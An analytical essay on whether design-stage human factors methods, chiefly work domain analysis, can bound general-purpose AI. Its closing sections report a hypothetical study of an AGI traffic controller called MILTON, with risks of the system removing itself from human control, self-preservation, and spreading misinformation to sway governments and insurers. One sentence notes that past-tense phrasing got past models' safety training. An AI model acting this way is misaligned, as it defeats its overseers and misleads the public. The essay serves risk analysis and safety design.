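# Whether general-purpose AI has a bounded work domain that design-stage analysis can model

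## The objection and the terms it uses

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people, technology and organisations work together, and the use of that knowledge to design systems. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) describes the field's subject as the conditions that shape what people do in real work, as opposed to the mechanisms of individual reasoning. Practitioners in the field have studied industrial plants, aircraft, hospitals and military command systems, and more recently artificial intelligence.

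Part of their work is design-stage analysis, which they do before a system is in use, while its design can still be changed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on software with machine-learning components, argues that hazard analysis (a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm) is particularly effective early in development, when it can still help designers build in controls. Analysts can start with very little information about a design. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, a methodological report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, mention a comparison of rival proposals for an airborne early warning aircraft, made before anyone could say what the equipment would look like or where it would sit.

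What analysts do need is some account of the system and its surroundings. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that the most advanced AI is safe, safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards. General-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks or which developers can adapt to them, seems to leave nothing definite to scope. Written out, the objection runs:

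1. A design-stage method can specify safe limits for a system only if analysts know the domain in which the system will work: where its boundary runs, what purposes it serves and what resources it contains.
2. General-purpose AI has no domain of which analysts can know these things.
3. Therefore design-stage methods cannot specify safe limits for general-purpose AI.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its two premises. Safety engineers have put forward versions of both. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wrote that general models lack a defined operating envelope and have so many possible applications that evaluating their risks has become intractable. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with household robots. Conventional hazard analysis lists the risks of a finite set of functions fixed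 in advance, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such set. In one example, a robot is told to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. It brakes hard to avoid the child, and the soup spills and scalds the child.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to list physical attributes instead of functions (children move suddenly, liquids slosh under braking). A language model then combines these attributes, which turned 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios. The method still needs a rule base that experts write beforehand and a specification of the robot's hardware, such as its maximum deceleration. Their case is therefore against lists of functions, and it remains open whether a method that describes a domain in some other way would have the same problem.

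### Work domain analysis

Work domain analysis, one such method, is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a framework that Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Later phases cover the activities the work requires, the strategies for carrying them out, the division of labour and the workers' skills.

The framework is based on the premise that designers cannot foresee everything. Naikar and colleagues explain that in a highly automated plant, computers handle routine conditions and people are there mainly to handle unfamiliar ones, for which no procedure exists. Analysts therefore describe the boundaries of acceptable performance: the objectives workers must meet, the requirements on the work and the resources available. Within those boundaries, workers may work in any order and any way they like. The "safe limits" in the argument above are boundaries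 of this kind.

A work domain, then, consists of the purposes, values, functions and physical resources within which work is done, whoever does it and whatever the task. Analysts usually model it with an abstraction hierarchy of five levels. Naikar and colleagues illustrate the levels with a home, first as a whole and then room by room:

| Level | What analysts record | The whole home | The kitchen |
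|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Why the system exists, and what its surroundings demand of it | Shelter, well-being, compliance with residential laws | Meals and drinks, health, saving time |
| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress towards the purposes | Chores below a set number of hours a week; low risk of intrusion | Spending below a weekly limit; good nutrition |
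| Purpose-related functions | What has to happen for the purposes to be met | Rest, recreation, housework | Storage, cooking, cleaning |
| Object-related processes | What the physical objects can and cannot do | Sleeping, laundering, showering | Heating, freezing, cutting |
| Physical objects | The things themselves and their layout | Bedroom, bathroom, study | Stove, fridge, sink |

The top three levels hold the reasons for what goes on in the home and the bottom two hold the resources. (Many studies use an older set of names: functional purpose, abstract function, generalised function, physical function and physical form.)

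Means-ends links join each level to its neighbours. The links down from an entry show how people can achieve it, and the links up show why it is there. Cooking links down to heating, which a stove, an oven or a microwave can supply. It links up to two criteria, because cooking at home helps keep spending under the weekly limit but adds to the hours of chores. Two functions can also compete for one object, as calls and the internet did for the single telephone line in the home of 2005. For someone trying to set limits on a system, much of the model's value is that it exposes side effects that a description of one task at a time would miss.

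Two rules limit the detail in the hierarchy. First, the links must be structural, so a fireplace may appear as a means of warmth, but "go down to the basement and light the fire" may not, because it is an action. Second, the entries must be categories, so "cooking" belongs in the model, but boiling pasta, baking a cake and frying fish do not, because they are instances of cooking. A modest number of categories can cover an unlimited number of instances, so the analysis can be finite even though the activities in a household are unlimited.

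Task analysis, the more familiar technique, describes the steps people take. If an observer spends a week watching a family come and go, the notes will show people entering by the front door, but may not show anyone climbing in through a window unless someone forgot the keys that week. A domain model shows the doors, the windows and the chimney, so it covers a window entry after forgotten keys whether or not anyone has seen or imagined that event. Similarly, a finite floor plan covers the infinite possible routes through the house. Naikar and colleagues call this property event-independence, meaning that the constraints in the model hold across situations, including novel ones.

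Work domain analysis is event-independent, meaning it is designed to cover unforeseen events, so the objection cannot rest on the observation that people will do unforeseen things with AI. But event-independence holds only because a work system's purposes and physical resources stay the same from one situation to the next. Naikar and colleagues write that what an object can do is unalterable unless the properties of the object change. If the objection is right, the properties of general-purpose AI do change after the analysis is done, and the analysis no longer describes what the AI can do.

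### General-purpose AI, models and deployments

The broadest expert definition currently available comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. Its glossary defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, in contrast to narrow AI, which does one thing or a few very similar things, such as playing chess. The definition requires breadth but not human-level ability. It covers chatbots and coding agents, and also programs that predict the structure of biological molecules, on the grounds that developers can adapt these programs to many uses.

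The term general-purpose AI is therefore much wider than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The difference matters because several human factors studies are about AGI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *When tomorrow comes* that AGI's risks are hard to identify because it does not exist yet. People already use general-purpose AI every day, and it is hard to analyse because of its scope.

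A second distinction is between the model and the deployment. The model is the trained network before anyone builds it into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. A deployment is a model in use in one setting, with its users, tools, permissions, rules and supervision. A shop's customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model is one deployment, and the same model may also be summarising contracts for a law firm. The nearest term in the report's glossary is "deployment environment", which covers the use case and its technical and institutional context.

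### Three grounds for the second premise

People who say that general-purpose AI has no bounded domain may mean any of three things, and each poses a problem for a different part of the abstraction hierarchy.

One is open-ended deployment. Bengio and colleagues describe open-ended domains as environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. Even small variations can defeat a test. For example, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. For a domain analyst, the variety of requests is the smaller problem. Naikar and colleagues separate goals, which change with the situation (entertaining friends, cleaning the bathroom), from purposes, which persist (shelter). By this distinction, a pupil's question to a tutoring program is a goal, and a million different questions do not change the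 program's purpose. The larger problem is that the model's developer may not know the purposes at the top of the hierarchy, such as whether customers will use the model for tutoring, advertising or medical advice.

Emergent abilities cause difficulty at a lower level, which records what the objects in the domain can do. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the standard definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts a well-known example with three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%, though nobody had designed them to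 do addition. Khlaaf attributes this to the way engineers build machine-learning models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they will learn. An engineer can calculate the flow of water through a dishwasher from the diameter of its pipes, but cannot calculate a neural network's score on addition from its design, so the analyst has to wait until the model is trained and then test it. How often abilities emerge unpredictably is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

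The remaining ground for the objection is that capability keeps growing after training. Post-training enhancement is anything that makes a finished model more capable, such as tools, better prompting, further tuning or more computation at the time of use. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 a growing share of progress has come from such techniques, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger training runs. Developers also add software that gives models memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and they keep updating systems after release. An inventory of resources that is correct at release can therefore be wrong some months later. But somebody has to decide to install a new tool, which is not true of an emergent ability, and that person could review the analysis first.

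The two main fields in this dispute use the word "emergent" differently. In human factors and safety engineering, emergent behaviour comes from the interaction of parts. Khlaaf uses the term this way, and the title of *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2022), a study of a future AGI that manages road transport, is most naturally read in the same sense. The scalded child is also an example, although neither the robot nor the child acquired a new ability. In machine learning, the word describes an ability of a single model that its makers did not predict. Complexity scientists use it in a third way. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, and they think that few of the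 abilities called emergent in language models qualify. Showing that human factors methods can forecast emergent risks therefore does not show that anyone can forecast emergent abilities, and interaction effects may still be open to analysis even if abilities are unpredictable.

### The reply

Those who object usually accept much of this about the model but say analysts can study a single deployment instead, where somebody has already chosen the purpose, the users and the tools. Khlaaf asks for a risk assessment of each intended use, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI models cannot be safe in isolation. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise described system safety engineering for AI as covering all the parts of a system and the broader context in which it operates.

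Scoping deals most directly with open-ended use, because choosing a deployment means choosing a purpose. It does less about undiscovered abilities. The shop's chatbot has all the abilities of its underlying model, including any its developer has not found, and the shop can restrict only the tools and permissions through which those abilities affect the world.

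## What work domain analysis requires of a boundary

According to the method's own texts, analysts choose the boundary of a system's domain afresh for each study. The first premise of the objection is that analysts must know the domain, including its boundary, before they can set limits on the system's behaviour. This makes the boundary sound like a fact about the system that they have to discover.

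### How analysts draw the line

Naikar and colleagues divide work domain analysis into nine steps, and analysts set the boundary in the third. They first decide what the analysis is for, and then work out how much time, money and staff they have. Next they choose the "focus system", the part of the world they will model, and treat everything else as its environment. For someone planning to renovate the inside of a house, the focus system can include the rooms and exclude the garden, the garage and the driveway. If the owner can afford to renovate only two rooms, the analysis of the same house may shrink to those two.

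*Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990), an earlier working paper from Risø, requires only an informal definition at this stage. The definition covers who does the work, what the work is, what objectives and constraints apply, what equipment people use and whom they serve. Someone who knew a power station or a hospital reasonably well could write it in half a page.

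According to Naikar and colleagues, no boundary is the correct one, because something outside it will usually affect something inside. They call boundaries "essentially artificial divisions" that keep an analysis to a useful size. The choice is not arbitrary, though, and they give two rules for it from Rasmussen and colleagues. The first is to draw the boundary so that things inside it affect each other more than they affect things outside. Moving a bed probably means moving other furniture in the bedroom, but is unlikely to affect the kitchen. The second is to draw it where relatively little information crosses, as between one household and its neighbours. A rough sign that a boundary satisfies both rules is that people already have a proper name for what it encloses, such as the name of a company or a room.

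These rules give conflicting results for AI. A model has a proper name, which is a rough sign that it would make a good focus system. But a copy of the model in a law firm exchanges information with the firm's lawyers and documents, and normally none with the copy that answers questions for a shop. By the traffic rule, the natural unit is therefore the firm or the shop. The rule about mutual effects is less decisive, because most events in the firm don't affect the shop, but an update to the underlying model can change both at once.

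Open systems are harder to bound than an almost closed one such as a nuclear power plant. *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models* (Burns, Bryant and Chalmers, 2005) models a warship. According to Naikar and colleagues, Burns's team found the boundaries of a naval system very difficult, if not impossible, to define, and recommended making such an analysis as broad as possible. Naikar and colleagues add that its breadth will depend on time and money. They say that a complete model of an open system is rarely possible, but analysts still have to set a boundary. They also suggest a quick trial run of the early steps, after which analysts can move the boundary if the resulting model looks useless.

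The instructions for work domain analysis require neither a closed domain nor a complete model of an open one. But if the boundary leaves out something that matters, the limits that analysts derive from the model will leave it out too. The result may be as minor as an awkward door in a kitchen renovation, but a safety analysis may miss the hazard itself.

### Laws of nature and people's intentions

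Once analysts have a focus system, they ask what makes its behaviour regular enough to predict. Naikar and colleagues distinguish causal constraints, which come from physical laws, from intentional constraints, which come from people and include an organisation's objectives, rules of conduct, values and working habits. Both support prediction. Suppose a household wants its income to exceed its expenses, earns $500 a week and spends $450. If one member is considering a hobby that costs $100 a week, another can predict that they will probably decide against it, without knowing anything else about the hobby.

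Most systems contain both sorts of constraint, and the balance depends partly on the analyst's question. A home is mainly causal for someone who wants to know whether it keeps the rain out, and mainly intentional for someone who studies the well-being of the family. Naikar and colleagues take five categories of work system from a 1994 book by Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Goodstein, and arrange them from the most causal to the most intentional:

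| Kind of work system | Examples | Whose intentions count | What makes behaviour regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated plant | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants | The designers', through control systems and operating procedures | Laws of nature |
| Mechanised work under rules | Factories with mechanised production | Planners' and managers', through schedules, rules and objectives | Laws of nature for the machines; rules and objectives for the staff |
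| Organisations that run on their staff's intentions | Hospitals, offices, manual manufacturing | Senior management's, which staff turn into daily practice | Policies, plans, legislation, social conventions, staff motives |
| Institutions whose members set their own objectives | Universities, research institutes | Each member's, within the institution's objectives and resources | Institutional objectives, social conventions, personal objectives |
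| Systems for the "autonomous, casual user" | Public websites | Each user's, at the time of use | Each user's goals, values and preferences |

In an automated plant, the equipment sets the pace and workers serve the system, whereas a public website serves its users, who decide what the problem is when they arrive. Hospitals and offices fall in between, with workers and the system sharing control. Analysts can predict how a chemical plant will behave by working up from the bottom of the abstraction hierarchy, starting with the equipment, but for a hospital they have to work from the top down, starting with what its managers and staff are trying to do.

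Naikar and colleagues report the 1994 book's view that analysts can seldom define a set of intentions that holds for every casual user. They conclude that a model of a system for such users is very difficult, if not impossible, to construct "except in very general terms". This conclusion strongly supports the argument that general-purpose AI has no bounded domain. It comes from advocates of the method, who had ordinary websites in mind.

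A public chatbot belongs in the same category as those websites, because its users are strangers who have their own aims and whom nobody has hired, trained or briefed. A tool that drafts discharge letters in a hospital belongs with hospitals, where policy, law and professional habit shape how staff use it. A company's coding agent is harder to place. If managers decide which projects it works on and what it may change, it belongs with offices. If it works in a research group whose engineers choose their own projects, it is closer to a university. If it only runs a fixed sequence of tests and repairs every night, it resembles mechanised production. The same model could run in all of these settings, so the category cannot be a property of the model.

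The AI itself also needs a place in this scheme. Rasmussen and colleagues discuss systems that obey the laws of nature but are too complex and autonomous for anyone to predict in practice by tracing causes. They include computer programs among these and mention expert systems, the AI of the time, which applied rules taken from human specialists. They advise predicting such a system from its aims, its input and the limits on what it can do.

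That describes fairly well how people now deal with language models. But the predictions are only as good as the predictor's knowledge of the system's aims and limits. The programmers of an expert system could read the rules they had written, whereas the developers of a neural network have to test it to find out what it has learned. Analysts can still reason from the top down about a neural network, but they know less about its limits than the advice assumes.

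### A warship with loose boundaries

The frigate study is the best evidence that the method can handle an untidy domain. Burns and colleagues applied it to command and control on the Canadian navy's Halifax-class frigate, a ship with several purposes and a work domain that they describe as "loosely bound". To their knowledge, this was the most extensive analysis of a naval work domain. *A work domain analysis of shipboard Command and Control* (Chalmers, Burns and Bryant, 2001), an earlier report by the same three researchers, presents the results of a year's work, for which the navy gave them access to its simulation and training facilities ashore and at sea.

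Chalmers and colleagues dealt with the loose boundary by dividing the domain into separate models of the ship, the natural environment and external entities, from which they drew requirements. They added social and organisational constraints to the physical ones, and then constraints on gathering information. They modelled naval values as "soft" constraints, which influence a commander's decision without making any course of action physically impossible. By 2005 the analysis had grown to 38 submodels, from which Burns and colleagues extracted 132 information requirements for display design.

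Later work on the same class of ship had to extend the boundary beyond the ship to include one of the hardest decisions a crew can face. Chalmers and Lamoureux (2005), in *A Work-Centred Approach to Seeding the Development of Design Concepts*, interviewed three teams of operators about the most difficult situations they had faced and sorted their statements into a model with seven levels of detail. The widest level, "World", includes geopolitics and the weather, and the narrowest includes single items such as a weapon or the rudder. One statement was about whether to sacrifice the frigate to protect a more valuable vessel under its escort. Because this choice involves both vessels, the analysts placed it at a level wider than the ship, which includes the whole task group.

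Torenvliet, Jamieson and Chow (2008), in *Object Worlds in Work Domain Analysis*, modelled damage control on the same frigates and had to decide again what belonged in the domain. They used the idea of "object worlds", from a study of engineering design in which a mechanical engineer, an electrical engineer and a marketing manager each saw the same product differently. One class of ship therefore has at least two work domains, depending on whether the analyst is studying combat or damage control.

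If boundaries are a matter of choice, two teams might produce unrelated models of similar work. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, compared independently built models of two command and control environments and found similarities in their content and in the types of entries they included. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one comparison from one field, and the analysts presumably had similar training.

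Burns and colleagues' success with the frigate helps with general-purpose AI only in showing that analysts can work without a firm outer boundary. Weather, allies and enemies all affect the ship, and none of them stays within a fixed boundary. The ship had several purposes, but a navy had decided what they were, and the people who built the radar could say what it detects and at what range. The frigate therefore provides no evidence that analysts can work without definite purposes or without knowing what the equipment does.

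The study produced information requirements, which tell a designer what a crew needs to see but don't limit what a machine may do. In *Cognitive Work Analysis*, a review of the whole framework, Naikar (2011) reports that controlled experiments have shown that interfaces based on its concepts can improve performance. Naikar found that empirical evaluation was lacking for other applications, such as designing teams or defining training needs. The method therefore has a better record of helping people control a system than of specifying safe behaviour for a system that acts by itself.

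### Surprises inside fixed limits

The method's concern with unforeseen events came from studying accident records. Naikar recounts that in the 1960s Rasmussen's group at Risø, which was working on the reliability of nuclear reactor equipment, found that accidents happened even when the hardware was extremely reliable. The group then reviewed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of them, and the errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly every case, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. The group concluded that designers should give workers information about the domain itself.

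Naikar and Elix (2016) argue in *Integrated System Design* that complex work systems are mostly open and that unanticipated events are the greatest threat to them, so designers should aim above all to help workers adapt. In one of their examples, a fire department's rules forbid crews to approach a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described an incident in which opposing hoses were the main tactic. In another, aircraft carriers formally have a strict chain of command, but during complex operations junior personnel with the right information make critical decisions without waiting for approval, and who does what changes with the circumstances.

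Naikar and Elix think cognitive work analysis handles changes in what people do better than changes in how they organise themselves. They propose an extension that maps the possible ways of organising the work, which they say still needs validation. Even in the extended version, some things have to stay fixed. The fire department accepted improvisation as long as it served the organisation's goals and was unlikely to harm anyone. Crews could break a standard procedure, but the purpose of the job, the equipment on the truck and what that equipment could do stayed the same from one fire to the next.

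Purposes and physical resources both have to stay fixed because they set constraints, which Naikar defines as separating behaviour that is possible or acceptable from behaviour that is not. An action that is inconsistent with the purposes is always unacceptable, and nobody can use equipment to do something it lacks the functionality for. An analyst who does not know the purposes and what the equipment can do therefore cannot say which behaviour is unacceptable or impossible.

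Such a model could include an AI agent in the same way as other automation. Specialists have argued over whether automation belongs in a domain model, because it both does work and is a resource for work. Naikar and colleagues include it if workers control it or have to take it into account, and they record its availability, capabilities and limitations. They leave its sequences of behaviour to later phases of the analysis. An analyst therefore needs to state what an agent can and cannot do, but does not have to predict what it will do next.

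### Five levels for a public assistant

Suppose analysts try to model a general-purpose assistant that anyone can use through a website. It can search the web, run code, read files and, if the user allows it, connect to an e-mail account. They draw the boundary around the provider's service and leave the users outside. Naikar and colleagues supply prompts for each level of the hierarchy, and the answers might look like this:

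| Level | What the prompts ask | Possible entries | How well the level fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What needs does the system meet? What limits does its environment impose? | Help with whatever users ask; revenue; compliance with privacy and consumer law | The outside limits fill; the main purpose stays vague |
| Values and priority measures | How can anyone judge whether it achieves its purposes? | Accuracy, speed, privacy, low cost, low risk of injury | The criteria fill; thresholds and priorities do not |
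| Purpose-related functions | What functions do the purposes require? | Answering questions, drafting, translating, programming, tutoring, giving advice | The list has no natural end |
| Object-related processes | What can the objects do, and what can they not do? | Fetching web pages, running code, storing files, generating text | The tools fill; the model's limits stay open |
| Physical objects | What is there, and how is it arranged? | Trained model, servers, chat window, search tool, connections to other services | Fills, until the next update |

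The bottom level is the easiest. The provider knows which components it runs and how they connect, and can list them.

One level up, an engineer can still describe what the search tool retrieves and which files the code runner can reach, but the model is harder to describe. Naikar and colleagues warn against naming a complex object at this level and leaving its abilities to the reader's imagination. For example, the names "radar" and "electronic support system" do not tell a reader that the first senses the range and bearing of objects around it, while the second senses their bearing and identity. Saying that a model "generates text" is no more informative than naming it, because the phrase covers anything that can be written down, including a poem, a working program and instructions for making a poison.

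An analyst could list the abilities that tests have found in a model. This list would be useful but might be incomplete, because failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. In ordinary workplaces, where workers tend to know only the functions they use every day, Naikar and colleagues advise asking the engineers and technicians, who can describe everything the equipment does. But the engineers who build general-purpose AI also rely on tests to learn what it can do.

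The level of functions is vague for a different reason. Its entries should use the familiar vocabulary of a professional field, such as marketing and accounting for an office, or design and maintenance for a factory, but a public assistant has no such field. The analyst can write "answering questions", which belongs to no profession and excludes nothing, or list functions from every profession, such as diagnosis, bookkeeping and conveyancing, with no principle for when to stop. In a hospital or a factory, the purposes provide that principle, because a function belongs in the model only if some purpose requires it.

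Criteria at the values level are supposed to be general enough to apply to many kinds of organisation, so privacy, accuracy and a low risk of injury also apply to a general-purpose assistant. But these criteria are also meant to set priorities among the functions, and they fail to do so because the right priorities differ from one user to the next. "Maximise accuracy" is right for a pharmacist asking about a dose but wrong for a novelist who wants an invented medical history for a character, and the assistant serves both through the same chat window.

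At the top level, the outside limits are easy to specify, because privacy law and consumer law apply whatever the user wants. The provider's own objectives, such as making money, are also clear. The main purpose, meaning the need that the service meets in the world, is harder to specify. "Help with whatever users ask" is true and will probably still be true next year, but it is nearly useless as a limit on behaviour because it rules out almost nothing. Each user supplies the real purpose when they use the service, as expected for systems in the casual-user category.

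An unlimited range of questions does not by itself rule out work domain analysis. Naikar and colleagues mention that researchers tested the five levels on library systems as well as hospitals, and a public library also serves strangers who want to know about anything. But a library's part in the work mostly ends when the reader has the book. It does not draft the reader's contract, run the reader's program or send the reader's e-mail. An assistant that only found documents would be about as easy to model as a library, but one that does part of the user's own work brings the user's purposes into the domain, and the analyst does not know what they are.

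Even a very general work domain model has some use. Web access lets an assistant both look things up and send data out. An analyst who draws both links can see that a document from the user's files might leave by the same route that brings search results in, without having imagined any particular request or attack. The analyst could then propose a limit, such as blocking web access while the assistant has a confidential file open. An assistant with no connection to an e-mail account also cannot send e-mail from it, however capable the AI model is. These limits come from the tools, which the analyst can describe in detail in the hierarchy, but limits on what the assistant should tell a user about a drug, a lawsuit or a bridge would have to come from the levels that stay vague.

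### What has to hold steady

The first premise does not require the domain to be closed, since the frigate's was open. It also allows the domain to have several purposes. Rasmussen and colleagues' model of a hospital includes research and public opinion as well as curing patients. Nor do analysts have to list everything that might happen. Rasmussen and colleagues put the number of identified illnesses, and so of potential diagnoses, at about 500,000, but they modelled the hospital with a few dozen categories.

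The remaining requirement is that purposes and resources stay stable, which event-independence depends on. The public assistant example shows that they must also be specific enough to rule something out. A purpose such as "help with whatever users ask" is stable but gives a designer almost no guidance.

A domain can be steady without being permanent. Rasmussen and colleagues treat stability as a matter of degree, with power plants at the stable end and makers of personal computers and ladies' fashion at the other. A domain model can also accommodate a good deal of change, because the analyst can trace the effects along links already in the model. If a family decides to save $100 a week instead of $50, the effects run down the hierarchy to the choice between cooking and eating out. If the dishwasher breaks, they run up it to how the family divides the time available for chores.

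A new ability is different because the work domain model has no entry for it, so analysts have no links to follow. The analysis is wrong until somebody notices the ability and adds an entry.

With these corrections, the first premise would be that a design-stage method can specify safe limits for a system only if the system's purposes and resources, within a boundary that analysts choose, stay the same across situations and are definite enough to exclude some behaviour. This condition is weaker than the original, and a system can meet part of it. A public assistant fails the requirement on purposes from the first day. A hospital that uses the same model for discharge letters can state its purposes precisely, but would still have to show that it knows what the model can do.

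## Human factors studies of imagined general AI systems

Human factors researchers who have applied their methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI) had no real AGI to study, so they invented systems to analyse. An invented system can be as general as the researchers like, but they have to write down its purposes and resources before they can analyse it.

### Studying work that does not exist yet

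Designers of ordinary technology face a milder version of the same difficulty, which Woods and Dekker (2000) described as the envisioned world problem in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. A design team studies how people work now, but the tool it introduces will change that work, including what experts need to know and how things go wrong.

*Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) lists Woods and Dekker's four warnings about visions of future systems. There are always several plausible versions of the future, and each is vague about what working in it would be like. A vision can also contradict what researchers already know about the effects of such changes, and its advocates tend to be too confident that the consequences they predict will follow and that no others will.

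Miller and Feigh describe two ways of getting from the present to an envisioned future. In the technology-driven approach, engineers build the tool first, and people then develop workarounds for its faults or reject it. Their example is an automated air traffic control system that took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. In the work-driven approach, which they prefer, designers first ask what the future work will demand if people still have today's tools, and then ask what new tools would help.

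Miller and Feigh tried the work-driven approach on spacewalks. They wanted to design software for the astronaut who stays inside and supports the ones outside. In 28% of spacewalks up to July 2016, a significant problem needed immediate help from specialists on Earth. A radio signal takes between 4 and 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a crew there would have to manage without that help. Miller and Feigh interviewed flight controllers, watched footage going back to the Apollo missions and built abstraction hierarchies. They took the most care over the top three levels (purposes, values and functions) because these stay the same when the equipment changes.

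Miller and Feigh picked two functions from the hierarchies to carry into the future, keeping to the timeline and managing life support. They then took part in three NASA programmes that simulate missions on Earth, and built a laboratory simulation to compare paper tools with new software. The project took four years, about two of them spent on modelling. Even so, they write that they explored only a small part of the possible designs and relied on many assumptions.

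Their approach works when the purposes at the top of the hierarchy are stable and only the equipment is unknown. A spacewalk on Mars has much the same purposes as one in Earth orbit, and flight controllers can correct a bad model. An analyst who wants to treat AGI the same way has to find or supply a stable set of purposes.

### MILTON and the roads of 2050

McLean and colleagues gave their imagined AGI its purposes by assigning it to run road transport in one Australian state. The government-owned system is called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), and its four stated goals are safety, efficiency, a better environment and an economically sustainable road system. It controls autonomous vehicles, road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. They set the study around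 2050 to fit the forecasts of the time, and assumed that fully autonomous cars would share the roads with conventional ones.

The researchers developed this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current road transport functions an AGI could take over. In the other two, they built an abstraction hierarchy, starting with MILTON's goals and then asking what people, organisations, objects and infrastructure the system would contain. They also drew on an existing model of who controls what in Australian road transport. Much of the domain was therefore the present road system, but managed by MILTON.

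Six of the authors then met for two days to describe the same system as a set of networks, using a method called Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST). It uses three networks:

- The task network had five broad tasks, which the team divided into 37 smaller ones. The five were operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. The team drew 15 of the 20 possible links between them.
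- The social network had 33 actors, including MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers, social media and phone apps.
- The information network had 41 items that tasks and actors need, such as traffic status, crash data, MILTON's plans and its "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action.

Finally, the team combined the networks to show which items of information have to pass between which tasks, and between which actors.

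### Breaking a link

The combined networks are the starting point for the broken-links method. An analyst goes through the links, supposes each time that a piece of information fails to get across, and writes down what could go wrong. One of the most serious entries in the MILTON study came about like this:

1. The task network has a link from managing the AGI, the only one of the five tasks under human monitoring, to operating the AGI.
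2. One of the items that should pass along this link is MILTON's objective functions, which define what it is supposed to achieve.
3. The analyst supposes that the objective functions do not get across.
4. The analyst writes down a possible result. MILTON may choose its own functions, and may remove itself from its operators' control to achieve its own goals.
5. A second analyst reviews the entry, and the team classifies it as a risk that MILTON will remove itself from human control.

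Anyone with the same networks could repeat the first three steps almost mechanically. The fourth requires a theory of what an AGI does when it has no objectives. It might invent new ones, stop, or carry on with the last ones it had, and the networks don't show which is more likely. In discussing such risks, McLean and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop sub-goals such as acquiring resources and preventing its own deactivation. The alarming part of the entry therefore depends on a prior view of AGI, which a sceptic could reject while accepting the whole network.

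Other entries need no such theory. For example, if MILTON's human controllers do not receive its plans, they cannot check them and may lose control of the system. That is true of almost any powerful automated system, whatever abilities it turns out to have. A designer can turn this entry directly into a requirement that controllers be able to see the plans. McLean and colleagues argue that the controllers also need access to MILTON's data and simulations.

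### The 363 risks

Breaking the task links produced 141 risks and breaking the social links produced 222. The team sorted them into categories, and one risk could belong to several:

| Category | Risks from task links | Risks from social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
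| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the first four categories correspond to MILTON's stated goals. The total of 363 counts risks without weighting them by likelihood or severity, so it does not measure how dangerous MILTON would be. The total also depends on how finely the analysts divided the information. If they had split "traffic status" into speed and congestion, they would have had more links to break and probably more risks to count.

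Many entries are also rather obvious. One is that if crash data does not reach MILTON, the roads will be less safe. McLean and colleagues present harm to learning and self-improvement as a core finding, and they coded nearly every risk as a setback to the improvement of MILTON, the roads or both. But the method covers only missing information, and a system that learns from information will nearly always learn less without it.

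According to McLean and colleagues, earlier research on AGI had not identified the public relations risks. If MILTON does not tell the public how it is performing against its goals, people may stop trusting it, which could lead to its removal. This risk comes from the details of MILTON's job, and an analyst who considered AGI without a specific job would have no reason to think about its relations with the public.

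McLean and colleagues concluded from the social network that MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, and would have to reach them through apps, the media and social media. It could also use these channels to spread misinformation to pursue its goals. For example, it might run a campaign to get fallible human drivers off the roads, lobby governments against them or influence insurers to raise their premiums. The researchers could identify these channels without testing MILTON's ability to manipulate people.

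The team drew a wide boundary for this analysis, so although the imagined system has one job, the model includes insurers and social media as well as cars and traffic lights. Some of the most worrying behaviour in the model would take place far from any road.

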